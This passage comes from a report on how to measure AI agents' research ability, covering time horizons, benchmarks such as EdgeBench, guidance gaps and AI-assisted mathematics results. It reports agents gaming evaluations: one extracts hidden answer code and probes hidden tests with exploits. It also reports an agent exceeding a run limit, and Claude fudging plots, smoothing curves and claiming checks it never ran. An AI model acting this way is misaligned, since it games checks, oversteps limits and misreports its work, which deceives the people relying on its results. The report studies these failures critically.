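METR's time horizon is based on whether an agent finishes a task, while *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, measures how far an agent gets as it keeps working. It has 134 tasks, and the recorded estimates of expert effort average 57.2 hours and go up to 320.

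| Kind of task | Number | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Choose and refine models using real research data |
| Systems and software engineering | 36 | Change thousands of lines in a large program |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 | Improve search methods for problems too large to solve exactly |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | Prepare a document in finance, law, health or education |
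| Formal mathematics | 13 | Build a proof that a computer can check |
| Games and simulators | 8 | Learn a game made for people |

An agent works in a sealed workspace where it can run its own tests any number of times. For an authoritative result, it submits its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The benchmark also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each made three 12-hour attempts at every task.

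Progress on single tasks was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. The average over all tasks followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half that ceiling. With a ceiling of 60 points, a midpoint of two hours and β = 1, an agent would have 30 points after two hours, 45 after six and about 51 after twelve, so the second six hours would add about six points. The curve is logistic like METR's, but it rises with the logarithm of the agent's own time, while METR's falls with the logarithm of human time.

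The curve accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score. When the researchers fitted it to the first 6.5 hours alone, it predicted the scores up to the twelfth hour with a typical error below one point. The average scores rise smoothly partly because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging many tasks evens out the jumps. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well.

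A more useful finding for dividing up work is that one continuous run outperformed several independent restarts, so agents were learning from their earlier attempts. Among models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning roughly doubled every three months. That is close to METR's doubling time, although the two measure different things.

An agent that scores 50 points on a 57-hour task does not have a 57-hour horizon, because it may not have finished anything that a person would accept. Some of the tasks are also unconventional. Many of the scientific problems have no known best answer. In the professional tasks, some agents receive several rounds of criticism modelled on a client's review, and in formal mathematics they get structured hints. The task designers prepared this help in advance, but it guides the agent as a researcher's corrections would, so success after several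 rounds is closer to the coder level than to completing an ordinary request. The software tasks, where an agent works towards a fixed specification with tests, provide the best evidence about the assistant level.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Benchmark tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, objects that workplace tasks often depend on one another and on other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau.

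Automatic scoring also misses faults that a colleague would notice. According to METR's research notes, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted a general index of AI capabilities into horizons, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

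Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and were lower than the maintainers' times predicted. The sample was small, but if that range applied generally, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to between 27 minutes and 1.6 hours of work for someone who knows the project, and a 40-hour horizon to between about two and eight hours. The conversion matters to any team deciding what to delegate, since its members estimate tasks by how long the work would take them.

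The definition of the assistant level answers some of the objection, because it covers only tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, so an agent can qualify without being able to handle office politics. But an ordinary request is much shorter than METR's instructions, which give a newcomer everything needed to start. An agent told to "run our standard evaluation" has to find out which evaluation is standard and where the program is. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled when they had to seek out relevant information themselves, so a long horizon on fully specified tasks may overstate what an agent can do with a one-line request.

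### Uncertain human times

After METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more. METR had measured human completion times for only five of them, and the other 26 times were estimates. Every model's time horizon depends on human completion times, and the longest tasks have the most influence on the horizons of the best models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. METR's usual method leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look quicker than they are. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people timed were systematically faster or slower than typical people, by as much as individuals differ from each other, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon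 could be 17 hours or 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying all human times by the same factor multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. A bias that grows with difficulty would not cancel out. If METR tended to give the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

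The choice of tasks can also affect the trend somewhat, as METR said in January. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the main suite over the same period. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easier tasks.

Equal ratios of human time don't always correspond to equal steps in difficulty for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human time converts into difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend a straight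 line assume that future doublings will be about as hard as past ones, which was not true in that range.

### Saturation, contamination and cheating

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Lee's example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is little room for higher scores.

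METR's suite saturates differently, because METR needs tasks that an agent usually fails in order to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR counted 19 tasks in the suite with estimated human completion times above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. By June, METR (2026) could not set an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks.

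The natural remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November, but it is harder to measure how long these take humans. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take four weeks away from their jobs. Estimating the human times instead would cost less but make them uncertain again.

A test is contaminated if its answers, or the idea a model is supposed to discover, were in the model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering the answer. METR guards against this by keeping tasks private and using only providers that agree not to retain its data. ByteDance Seed has published 51 of its 134 tasks and withheld the rest. The issues from METR's own software are a useful check because they were uncontaminated, and agents still did about as well on them as the contractors' times predicted.

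At the assistant level, some familiarity with a task is harmless. A conventional task has an established method, which a model should have learned in training, just as a statistician should have learned McNemar's test. Familiarity becomes a problem when the model already knows the answer to the particular case, because a team's next analysis will have a different answer.

An agent can also find the answer during the test. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating in its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its early submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR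 detected and counted these attempts, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often they occur. Cheating is a practical fault in an assistant as well as a measurement problem, because an agent that games a hidden test might also copy a replication figure from the paper instead of computing it.

### From a long horizon to a level

A time horizon of a working week is strong evidence that a model is at the assistant level for well-specified software and machine learning tasks that take a few hours. The tasks a team can safely delegate are shorter than the horizon because the team wants more than 50% reliability and measures task length by how long its own members would take. The evidence does not necessarily apply to literature searches or statistical analyses. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons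 to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

An even longer horizon would not show that an agent has reached the researcher level, because a task's length is separate from its novelty. Rewriting a large program in another language could take a person six months without requiring a new idea. Thinking of a new data filter and testing it might take an afternoon. A six-month horizon would show that an agent can keep a long project on course, which is only part of doing research.

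The method also leaves the agent little room to make an original contribution. To time a task, METR needs people to complete it, or at least to know enough about the solution to estimate how long it would take. Somebody has already chosen the problem, decided what counts as success and written a program to score it, and these are among the main decisions a researcher-level agent would have to make. An agent might still find a new solution to one of METR's open-ended engineering tasks, such as a faster way to train a model. But the score would rise equally whether the agent invented the technique or remembered it from a paper, so someone would have to read the solution and search the literature to find out which.

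## The coder level: completing unfamiliar work under detailed guidance

The guidance a coder-level model needs can take several forms. In each, the person guiding the model makes a different decision for it, so judging what the model contributed requires checking what the person supplied.

### Five kinds of guidance

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to extend published AI studies with experiments whose solutions are not public. One of the original studies gave language models the definition of an invented word and tested whether they could understand it in a sentence. The extension instead gives new meanings to real English words, to test whether the old meaning interferes and whether it interferes more for common words than for rare ones. The agent has to change the original program so that it produces the new sentences.

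A person could help with this task in at least five ways.

| Kind of guidance | What the person might write | Decision the person makes |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller specification | "Use four groups of words, from very common to very rare." | What the experiment compares |
| Decomposition into steps | "Build the word lists, find the inflected forms, replace the words, then rerun the tests." | How to divide and order the work |
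| Background knowledge | "The frequency list counts 'run' and 'ran' separately." | Which facts matter |
| Correction | "Some replacements are singular where the sentence needs a plural." | Whether the work is right, and where the fault lies |
| Choice between attempts | "Keep the third version." | Which result counts |

Specification is the hardest of these to separate from the goal. If the person cares about four particular groups of words, naming them only clarifies the goal. But if the person just wants to know whether frequency matters, choosing the groups is part of designing the experiment, and naming them leaves the agent one less decision to make.

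Choosing between attempts can have a large effect, even though it looks like the smallest contribution. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of three has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A person who can recognise the correct version therefore raises the success rate from 33% to 87% without explaining anything. An automatic test could do the same, but new results often don't have one.

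### The guidance gap

The guidance gap measures how much a model depends on such help:

guidance gap = success rate with the steps supplied − success rate without them

Both rates have to come from the same tasks, model, harness and computing budget. These invented figures show how to interpret the gap on unfamiliar tasks.

| Without the steps | With the steps | Gap | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
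| 10% | 80% | +70 points | The model is at the coder level. |
| 80% | 85% | +5 points | The model hardly needs the steps. |
| 5% | 10% | +5 points | The model can't carry out the steps, or the steps are faulty. |
| 60% | 30% | −30 points | The steps lead the model away from a method it could manage. |

A large gap between a model's results on unfamiliar tasks with and without detailed guidance marks the coder level, because it shows that the model can do the work but can't work out how to do it alone. The same gap on conventional tasks would place the model below the assistant level.

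When both rates are high, the model may be ready for a test of the researcher level, but the task may also have been more familiar than it looked, for example because the solution was in the training data. When both are low, someone should check whether a person can succeed by following the same steps. If a person can, the model is below the coder level on that kind of work.

The gap between a model's success rates with and without guidance means little unless both rates are given. In *MatToolBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 queried materials databases with and without field-specific instructions. Removing the instructions lowered its success rate from 85% to 75% on OPTIMADE, which uses a standard query format, and from 15% to 0% on the Materials Project. The gaps are similar, at 10 and 15 points, but the model barely needed the instructions for OPTIMADE, while it failed most Materials Project queries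 even with them.

As models improve, the gap on a given task should first grow, because they become able to follow the steps, and then shrink, because they stop needing them.

### Experiments from 2024 and 2025

Two benchmarks from 2024 test programming for research. SciCode contains problems from working scientists, and *AI for Auto-Research* lists it as research-level coding across mathematics, physics and chemistry. In ScienceAgentBench, models write programs that reproduce data analyses from published papers. Both include optional background knowledge from experts, so researchers can compare a model's results with and without it.

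Edwards and colleagues varied the amount of help more finely, giving 12 agents the same 12 extensions with only an instruction, with added hints about where to look in the code, and with step-by-step guidance as well. The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, succeeded 33% of the time without hints and 43% with them. With five runs of each task, the standard error of that ten-point gain is about nine points, so it is weak evidence that hints helped. Agents that had never succeeded without hints tended to gain less from them, as one would expect of models too weak to follow the steps.

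Two features of the experiment probably kept the gap small. Even the plain instruction contained the hypothesis and an outline of how to test it, so Edwards and colleagues were comparing a lot of guidance with even more. The agents also could not run their programs, which made it hard for them to find their own mistakes. Of 24 errors the researchers classified in programs that ran but gave the wrong result, 16 needed only a small local fix. A person could have corrected many of these programs, although even the experts who had written the correct solutions sometimes struggled to find the error.

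*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) examines which form of help works best. It uses a public competition in which people had cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under three. An agent receives one record-holding program and tries to match the next record. Its score is the share of the human speed-up that it recovers. For example, if one record took 10 minutes, the next took 8 and the agent's program took 9.2, the agent would score 40%.

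Without hints, every agent averaged less than 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini did much better with pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps in half-formal language:

| Help given to o3-mini | Average share of the speed-up recovered, across five search methods |
|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40% to 43% |
| Description in ordinary prose | 16% to 26% |
| Short paper about the change | 12% to 25% |

All three hints described the same improvement. Knowing the idea helped this model much less than having someone break it into steps.

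Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build on its own earlier programs, with all three hints each time. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program instead, it recovered about 60% of the second speed-up. A correct starting program is therefore valuable guidance, separate from the hints.

### When guidance makes a model worse

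*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on twenty tasks from published research on language models, with and without the published solution. The model did worse with the solution, averaging 13.9 compared with 24.0 without it, on a scale where a simple baseline scores near 0 and the published solution near 80.

The effect depended on the kind of task. Seeing the solution raised the model's score from 13.0 to 22.7 on designing loss functions, the measures of error that training is meant to reduce. On data augmentation, which means creating extra training examples, the score fell from 22.7 to 1.0. Wu and colleagues explain that the solution spared the model from exploring, which helped most where finding a method was the hard part. Elsewhere, the model tried to copy a solution that it couldn't program correctly, and did worse than with its own simple method. The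 scores for individual areas are uncertain because the benchmark has only 20 tasks across six areas.

Edwards and colleagues saw the same thing on a task about the board game Othello. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded every time without hints, when it wrote its own helper function. It failed every time with step-by-step guidance, because it couldn't use the helper function that the guidance named. The guidance wasn't wrong, since the best agent used the named function and succeeded every time.

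Sometimes a model fails because of the plan it was given. *From Plan to Action* (2026) analyses 21,120 runs of a software agent with four models and eight variations of a plan. The standard plan improved results, and periodic reminders of it could help further, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Even relevant extra steps could worsen results if they came early and didn't fit the way the model tackled problems.

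A good supervisor would notice that the agent was stuck and suggest another route. Experiments with fixed hints may therefore underestimate what a model could achieve with live guidance.

### Newer models

By late 2026, some models no longer needed hints that others still did. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) had agents measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent designs up to four heating experiments and fits a simulator to the temperatures. In 38 tasks, the simulator lacks something that affects the real plate, such as a glued joint. For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. At default settings, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5's did so only 62% of the time.

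Weston and colleagues then added a paragraph of advice to the instructions for Opus 5.5 and two smaller Claude models. Advice to widen the ranges made no difference. Another version described Astra's strategy of finding conditions in which the simulator is accurate and relying on the data from those. This version cut Opus's typical error by a factor of 2.5, but its success rate rose by only four points because its ranges also narrowed. The advice worked when the plate's conductivity changed with temperature, since the agent only had to heat the plate gently. It didn't help with the glued joint, which requires reasoning about what happens in different parts of the plate.

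More thinking helped Opus far more than the advice did. With no hint, its success rate was 97% at its second-highest reasoning setting, where it wrote about 47,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, compared with 3,500 by default. Testing it only at default settings would have made it look incapable of something it could do with more thinking. To measure the guidance gap fairly, evaluators should therefore give a model plenty of time to think before concluding that it needs help. However, the older and open-weight models in the study gained nothing detectable from higher settings.

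Thinking can't replace local knowledge. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), an agent manages two simulated workers who buy parts in Cairo and assemble desk lamps. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial on its own, and 9.2 with a one-page note about where to buy parts and who could do the wiring. The note raised Claude Opus 5.5's average from 2.2 to 4.6. Ahmed and Khalil had based the note on Sol's mistakes, which may be why Sol gained more. They ran Sol only five times with the note and five times without it, but the difference is too large to dismiss as chance.

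Although the task isn't research, research teams have similar local knowledge, such as which dataset contains errors. A gap caused by missing facts is easier to close than one caused by missing skill, because the team can write the facts down once and use them in every later project.

Models at this level also have to keep following guidance given earlier in a project. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 75 requests from researchers' real projects, along with the unfinished files and a summary of earlier instructions that still applied. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of seven models, met every requirement in 66.2% of tasks. Three weaker models passed about 69% of tasks when the checks covered only the requested output and general good practice, but between 28% and 40% when the checks also covered earlier decisions and the existing files.

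In one of these tasks, the agent had to repair a training program that had crashed. Two attempts got the training running again, but one also changed parts of the method the project was supposed to follow. Lin and colleagues did not test the models without the earlier instructions, so their results can't be used to calculate a guidance gap. The results do show that an agent can finish the current step while undoing an earlier one, and a supervisor who checks only the latest output would miss that.

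### A supervised calculation in particle physics

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, spent two weeks supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation, and later published an account of it on Anthropic's website. Collisions between electrons and positrons produce a spray of particles, and physicists summarise its shape in a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations break down at one point in the distribution of this number, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose it as the sort of problem a second-year doctoral student might get, with an established framework and steps that a supervisor could check.

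Schwartz first asked all the leading models to produce the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. In the supervised attempt, Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions. Schwartz did not edit files directly or paste in personal calculations, but could paste in text from other models.

Models supplied most of the plan. Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed one, then merged the best ideas at Schwartz's request. Claude divided the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages, worked through them and wrote a summary of each task. It still needed supervision, and at one point it declared a stage finished after 7 of its 14 tasks.

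By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft that looked professional. Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. Later, Claude produced a convincing plot with uncertainty bands, but it had left out one source of uncertainty that seemed too large and had altered the curve to make it smoother.

The most serious error was in the formula the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to identify the problem, then told Claude which part was wrong and asked it to derive that part again from first principles. Claude succeeded. In an intervention rate, which OpenAI tracks for its own agents, those hours of expert work would count as one short message.

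Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard checks to perform. Each one took Claude about five minutes and revealed more mistakes. GPT and Gemini checked the calculations too, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had failed to solve. In a few places, all three models missed the same terms, which Schwartz found.

The finished paper contains a new theorem, and Claude did all the calculations, but this is coder-level work because Schwartz chose the question, found the decisive error and decided which checks to run. Claude failed when given a bare request and succeeded under supervision, which fits the pattern of a large guidance gap, though a single project can't give a success rate. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

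Anthropic (2026) contrasts the project with one closer to the edge of the coder level. Physicists had calculated by hand the interactions of small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the results, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2 derived and proved the formula in about 12 hours. The central idea came from the model, although people supplied the question and the first cases.

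### Eleven published algorithms

*Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* describes much lighter supervision. The author usually named a field and had ChatGPT find a recent paper with public code and data. Claude Code then received the paper and a one-paragraph prompt to reproduce the published result and improve on it in at most 20 runs. It reported an improvement in all eleven projects, each within one working day.

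The agent usually chose what to measure, which data to use and which technique to try next. The author occasionally stepped in, for example to replace a dataset that was too small to be reliable. The author also caught the more serious problems. The agent had used the wrong dataset files in one case and synthetic data in another, and had presented the results without a warning. It had also aimed at the wrong baseline, partly because the prompt was ambiguous.

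The improvements are uncertain because the author did not audit the code or check whether anyone had already published the techniques. In the network security project, the original simulator was not available, so the agent built a substitute and tested 50 networks instead of the paper's 200. In a project on learning from graphs, the agent ignored the limit, continued to 38 runs, and finally beat the paper's method by replacing it with another. Since nobody established that the results were new and correct, they are not evidence for the researcher level, even though the agent had considerable freedom. They also can't be used to measure a guidance gap, because there was no comparison between more and less supervision.

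These projects and Schwartz's suggest that people can now leave much of the planning to the model. In all of them, the person contributed most by noticing that a plausible result was wrong. A team with a capable agent may therefore gain more from an expert who checks the results than from one who writes long instructions.

### Students need guidance too

Doctoral students also need a suitable problem, reminders about standard checks and someone to find their mistakes. Schwartz would have checked every step of a student's first project too. If the student's work counts as research, it may seem unfair to place a model with the same needs below the researcher level.

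Comparing a model to a student is fair for a single project, and the definitions would place both at the coder level. They differ over several projects. A student who has learned the standard checks uses them on the next project without a reminder, and after a few years can also choose the problem. If a model needs the same corrections every time, its supervisor has as much work on later projects as on the first.

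There is little direct evidence on whether a model's need for guidance falls with experience. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), GPT-4o improved only slightly with experience of simulated workplace tasks, but hints from people helped it much more on the hard ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and the newer agents in EdgeBench did learn from earlier attempts within a single long run. Schwartz gave Claude a file of standing rules, which is one way to carry lessons between sessions, but it only slightly reduced Claude's habit of claiming to have verified things it hadn't.

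Newer models do need less guidance. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 99% of the time on Weston and colleagues' tasks at its default setting, whereas Opus 5.5 had needed a higher setting. Schwartz judged that models had moved from the level of a first-year student to that of a second-year student between August and December 2025. But these gains come from the developers' training, so a team can't assume that its own corrections will make its agent more independent.

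A team could test whether an agent learns from supervision by giving it a series of related but different projects, letting it keep its notes, and measuring the guidance gap on each one. The notes from one project must not contain the answer to the next, or the agent could succeed by copying. If the gap shrank while the success rate with guidance stayed high, the agent would be learning from supervision.

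## The researcher level: what counts as an independent contribution

Claude's paper with Schwartz contains a new theorem but was still coder-level work, so novelty alone isn't enough for the researcher level. The contribution must also be correct and worth knowing, and the model must have made the main decisions that produced it. If a model multiplies two forty-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the answer is new and correct, but it isn't research because the answer isn't worth knowing.

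The level covers preliminary contributions, which may be small in some ways.

| Condition | How people check it | What may be small |
|---|---|---|
| New | Search the literature and ask specialists | The step beyond earlier work |
| Correct | Check the proof or repeat the experiment | The scope of the claim |
| Worth knowing | Ask specialists who took no part in the work | The number of people who care |
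| The model's own decisions | Read the prompts, the logs and the rejected attempts | The size of the project |

A preliminary proof can count as an independent contribution even if it settles only a special case and people rewrite it for publication, but not if it has a serious gap or someone else published it first.

### How to check each condition

A literature search that finds no earlier solution doesn't prove that a result is new. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes one from 1958 whose solution had appeared in 1961, in a side comment between two theorems. Most of the work was in an earlier paper in German. Many mathematicians missed the solution before OpenAI's GPT-5 found it. Bloom and others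 now post language models' failed searches on the website, and each one is some evidence that a later solution is new.

A computer can very reliably check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but it checks only the formal statement, which may not match the question people meant to ask. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, gave Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, 700 Erdős problems that the website listed as open. Mathematicians could mark 200 of its answers right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question as Erdős had intended it. The other 50 were valid but empty, because Aletheia tended to answer the easiest reading of a question. A computer would also accept a formal proof of such a misreading.

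Specialists have to judge whether a result is worth knowing, and sometimes only a handful of people in the world can. Asking them whether they would publish or use the result if a student had found it reduces the effect of excitement about AI on their judgment.

The condition about decisions requires a record of what people told the model and which attempts they discarded. Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card", which lists the important prompts and what the model produced in reply. Developers often publish less. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that only ten came with their prompts. Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had not described its procedure or failure rate. Leech and colleagues give the number of problems attempted as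 about 4,000.

Some of what a prompt contains isn't guidance. OpenAI published the prompt behind one of its proofs, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was meant to make the model put in enough effort. The prompt also told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents. Instructions like these would suit almost any problem, so they are part of the harness, whereas a hint that a particular theorem might help would be guidance.

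### Google DeepMind's grades for autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues suggest grading each AI-assisted result on two scales. The autonomy scale has three grades:

- H, primarily human: the model contributes only minor or auxiliary parts.
- C, collaboration: people and the model both contribute something essential.
- A, essentially autonomous: the model generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

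Significance is rated from 0 to 4. A level 0 result would suit a student competition or a doctoral exercise, and a level 1 result is new but falls short of a research paper. Level 2 is work that a respectable journal would publish, which includes most of what professional mathematicians write. Level 3 is a major advance, worthy of the five leading general journals, and level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

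| Result | Grade | Who did what |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry | A2 | People asked for them in three cases, and Aletheia calculated them correctly each time. |
| Erdős problem 1051 | A1 | Aletheia solved it from the published statement. |
| Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 | A0 | Aletheia solved the first completely and the others in part. |
| Inequalities for systems of particles that repel each other | C2 | Aletheia outlined the harder proof, and people worked out the details. |
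| Running time of a decision-making algorithm | H2 | Aletheia improved one bound in a proof by people. |

The eigenweights result clearly meets the researcher level. Aletheia worked without help and used methods from a different branch of mathematics that were unfamiliar to the people who had posed the problem. A person wrote the published paper because the mathematicians involved believe that only people can take responsibility for one, but Aletheia found the result.

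The solution to Problem 1051 is a good example of a preliminary contribution. It wasn't enough for a paper by itself, but mathematicians found it interesting enough to generalise, with some help from AI, and the generalisation became a paper.

The A0 results are doubtful as independent contributions. Level 0 means negligible novelty, and Feng and colleagues also give an A0 to problem 935, which someone had already solved. The grade therefore doesn't distinguish a minor new result from an old one.

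In the work on particles, Aletheia supplied the strategy and several key ideas, and two mathematicians turned them into a rigorous proof, which reverses the division of labour at the coder level. This case meets the researcher level only in part. Aletheia made the most important decisions, but it produced an outline rather than a complete proof. The mathematicians had also given the same prompt to other models and kept only Aletheia's output, the one they found useful.

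An H grade describes a whole paper, so it doesn't always show what the model did. In the work on the decision-making algorithm, Aletheia's argument gave a better bound than any the mathematicians or other models had found. That argument might meet the researcher level even though it is a small part of a human project.

Aletheia produced only 13 meaningful answers from 700 Erdős problems. Nine turned out to have solutions in the literature and four were new, two of them partial. OpenAI's October release covers about 9% of the problems attempted, and by OpenAI's count 63% of those results are full solutions, or roughly 6% of all the attempts. The two sets of problems differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Aletheia's record from December 2025 no longer shows what the best models can do.

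### Known results found again

OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) divides an earlier set of cases into known results that GPT-5 rediscovered, joint work with people, and new results. OpenAI warned that it had selected the cases and that they were not a systematic sample, so they show what GPT-5 could do when experts used it, but not how often it could do so.

A result can fall under more than one of the three headings, because whether it is new is a separate question from who made the decisions. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, and it wrongly answered that there were none of interest. Lupsasca then gave a fresh copy of the model a simpler version of the problem, without a black hole. The model solved that and then the original problem. This was a rediscovery, because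 Lupsasca had recently found the same symmetries, but it was also joint work, because Lupsasca chose the warm-up problem. Some of the new results were also joint work. On one Erdős problem, two mathematicians were stuck at the final step until GPT-5 contributed an idea.

A rediscovery can't meet the researcher level, but it can be good evidence of ability. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper about gradient descent, a standard method for minimising a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper proved that no step reduces the function by more than the step before it if the step size is at most 1/L, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change. It also proved that this can fail for step sizes above 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro extended the guarantee to step sizes up to 1.5/L in about 18 minutes.

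The second version of the paper had already reached 1.75/L, so the improvement was out of date. But GPT-5 Pro had not searched the web, and its proof was quite different from the one in the second version. If Bubeck had run the experiment before that version came out, the model would have produced a small new result.

If a model's proof is identical to a published one, that suggests the model did not produce it independently. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan gave GPT-5 a question about codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They later learned that Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, although GPT-5 Pro found his paper when someone asked about the problem from scratch. Feng and colleagues call the danger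 that a model will reproduce something from its training data without attribution "subconscious plagiarism".

Logs can show that a model didn't search the web for a result, but not whether it remembered the result from training. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found afterwards. That would be a much cleaner test of rediscovery, but it wouldn't work for a model already trained on the later mathematics.

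The best-known mistake of this kind came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to the news site AIChief, GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature. None was a new contribution, but some of the searches were impressive. For one problem, GPT-5 found a paper that used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. For part of another, it found a theorem about a slightly different question and supplied the short step connecting the two.

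Three months later, OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) credited GPT-5.2 with contributing to solutions of problems including 281 and 397. Feng and colleagues report that both already had solutions. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. The model's argument for problem 281 differed from the earlier one. A new proof of an old theorem can be a contribution, but only if its method is new and worth knowing.

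### The proof of the local smoothing conjecture

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026 is a much stronger case. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, gives the history. Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture in 1991. The conjecture is roughly that waves can focus intensely but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at its peak. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October, using a new auxiliary equation, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day.

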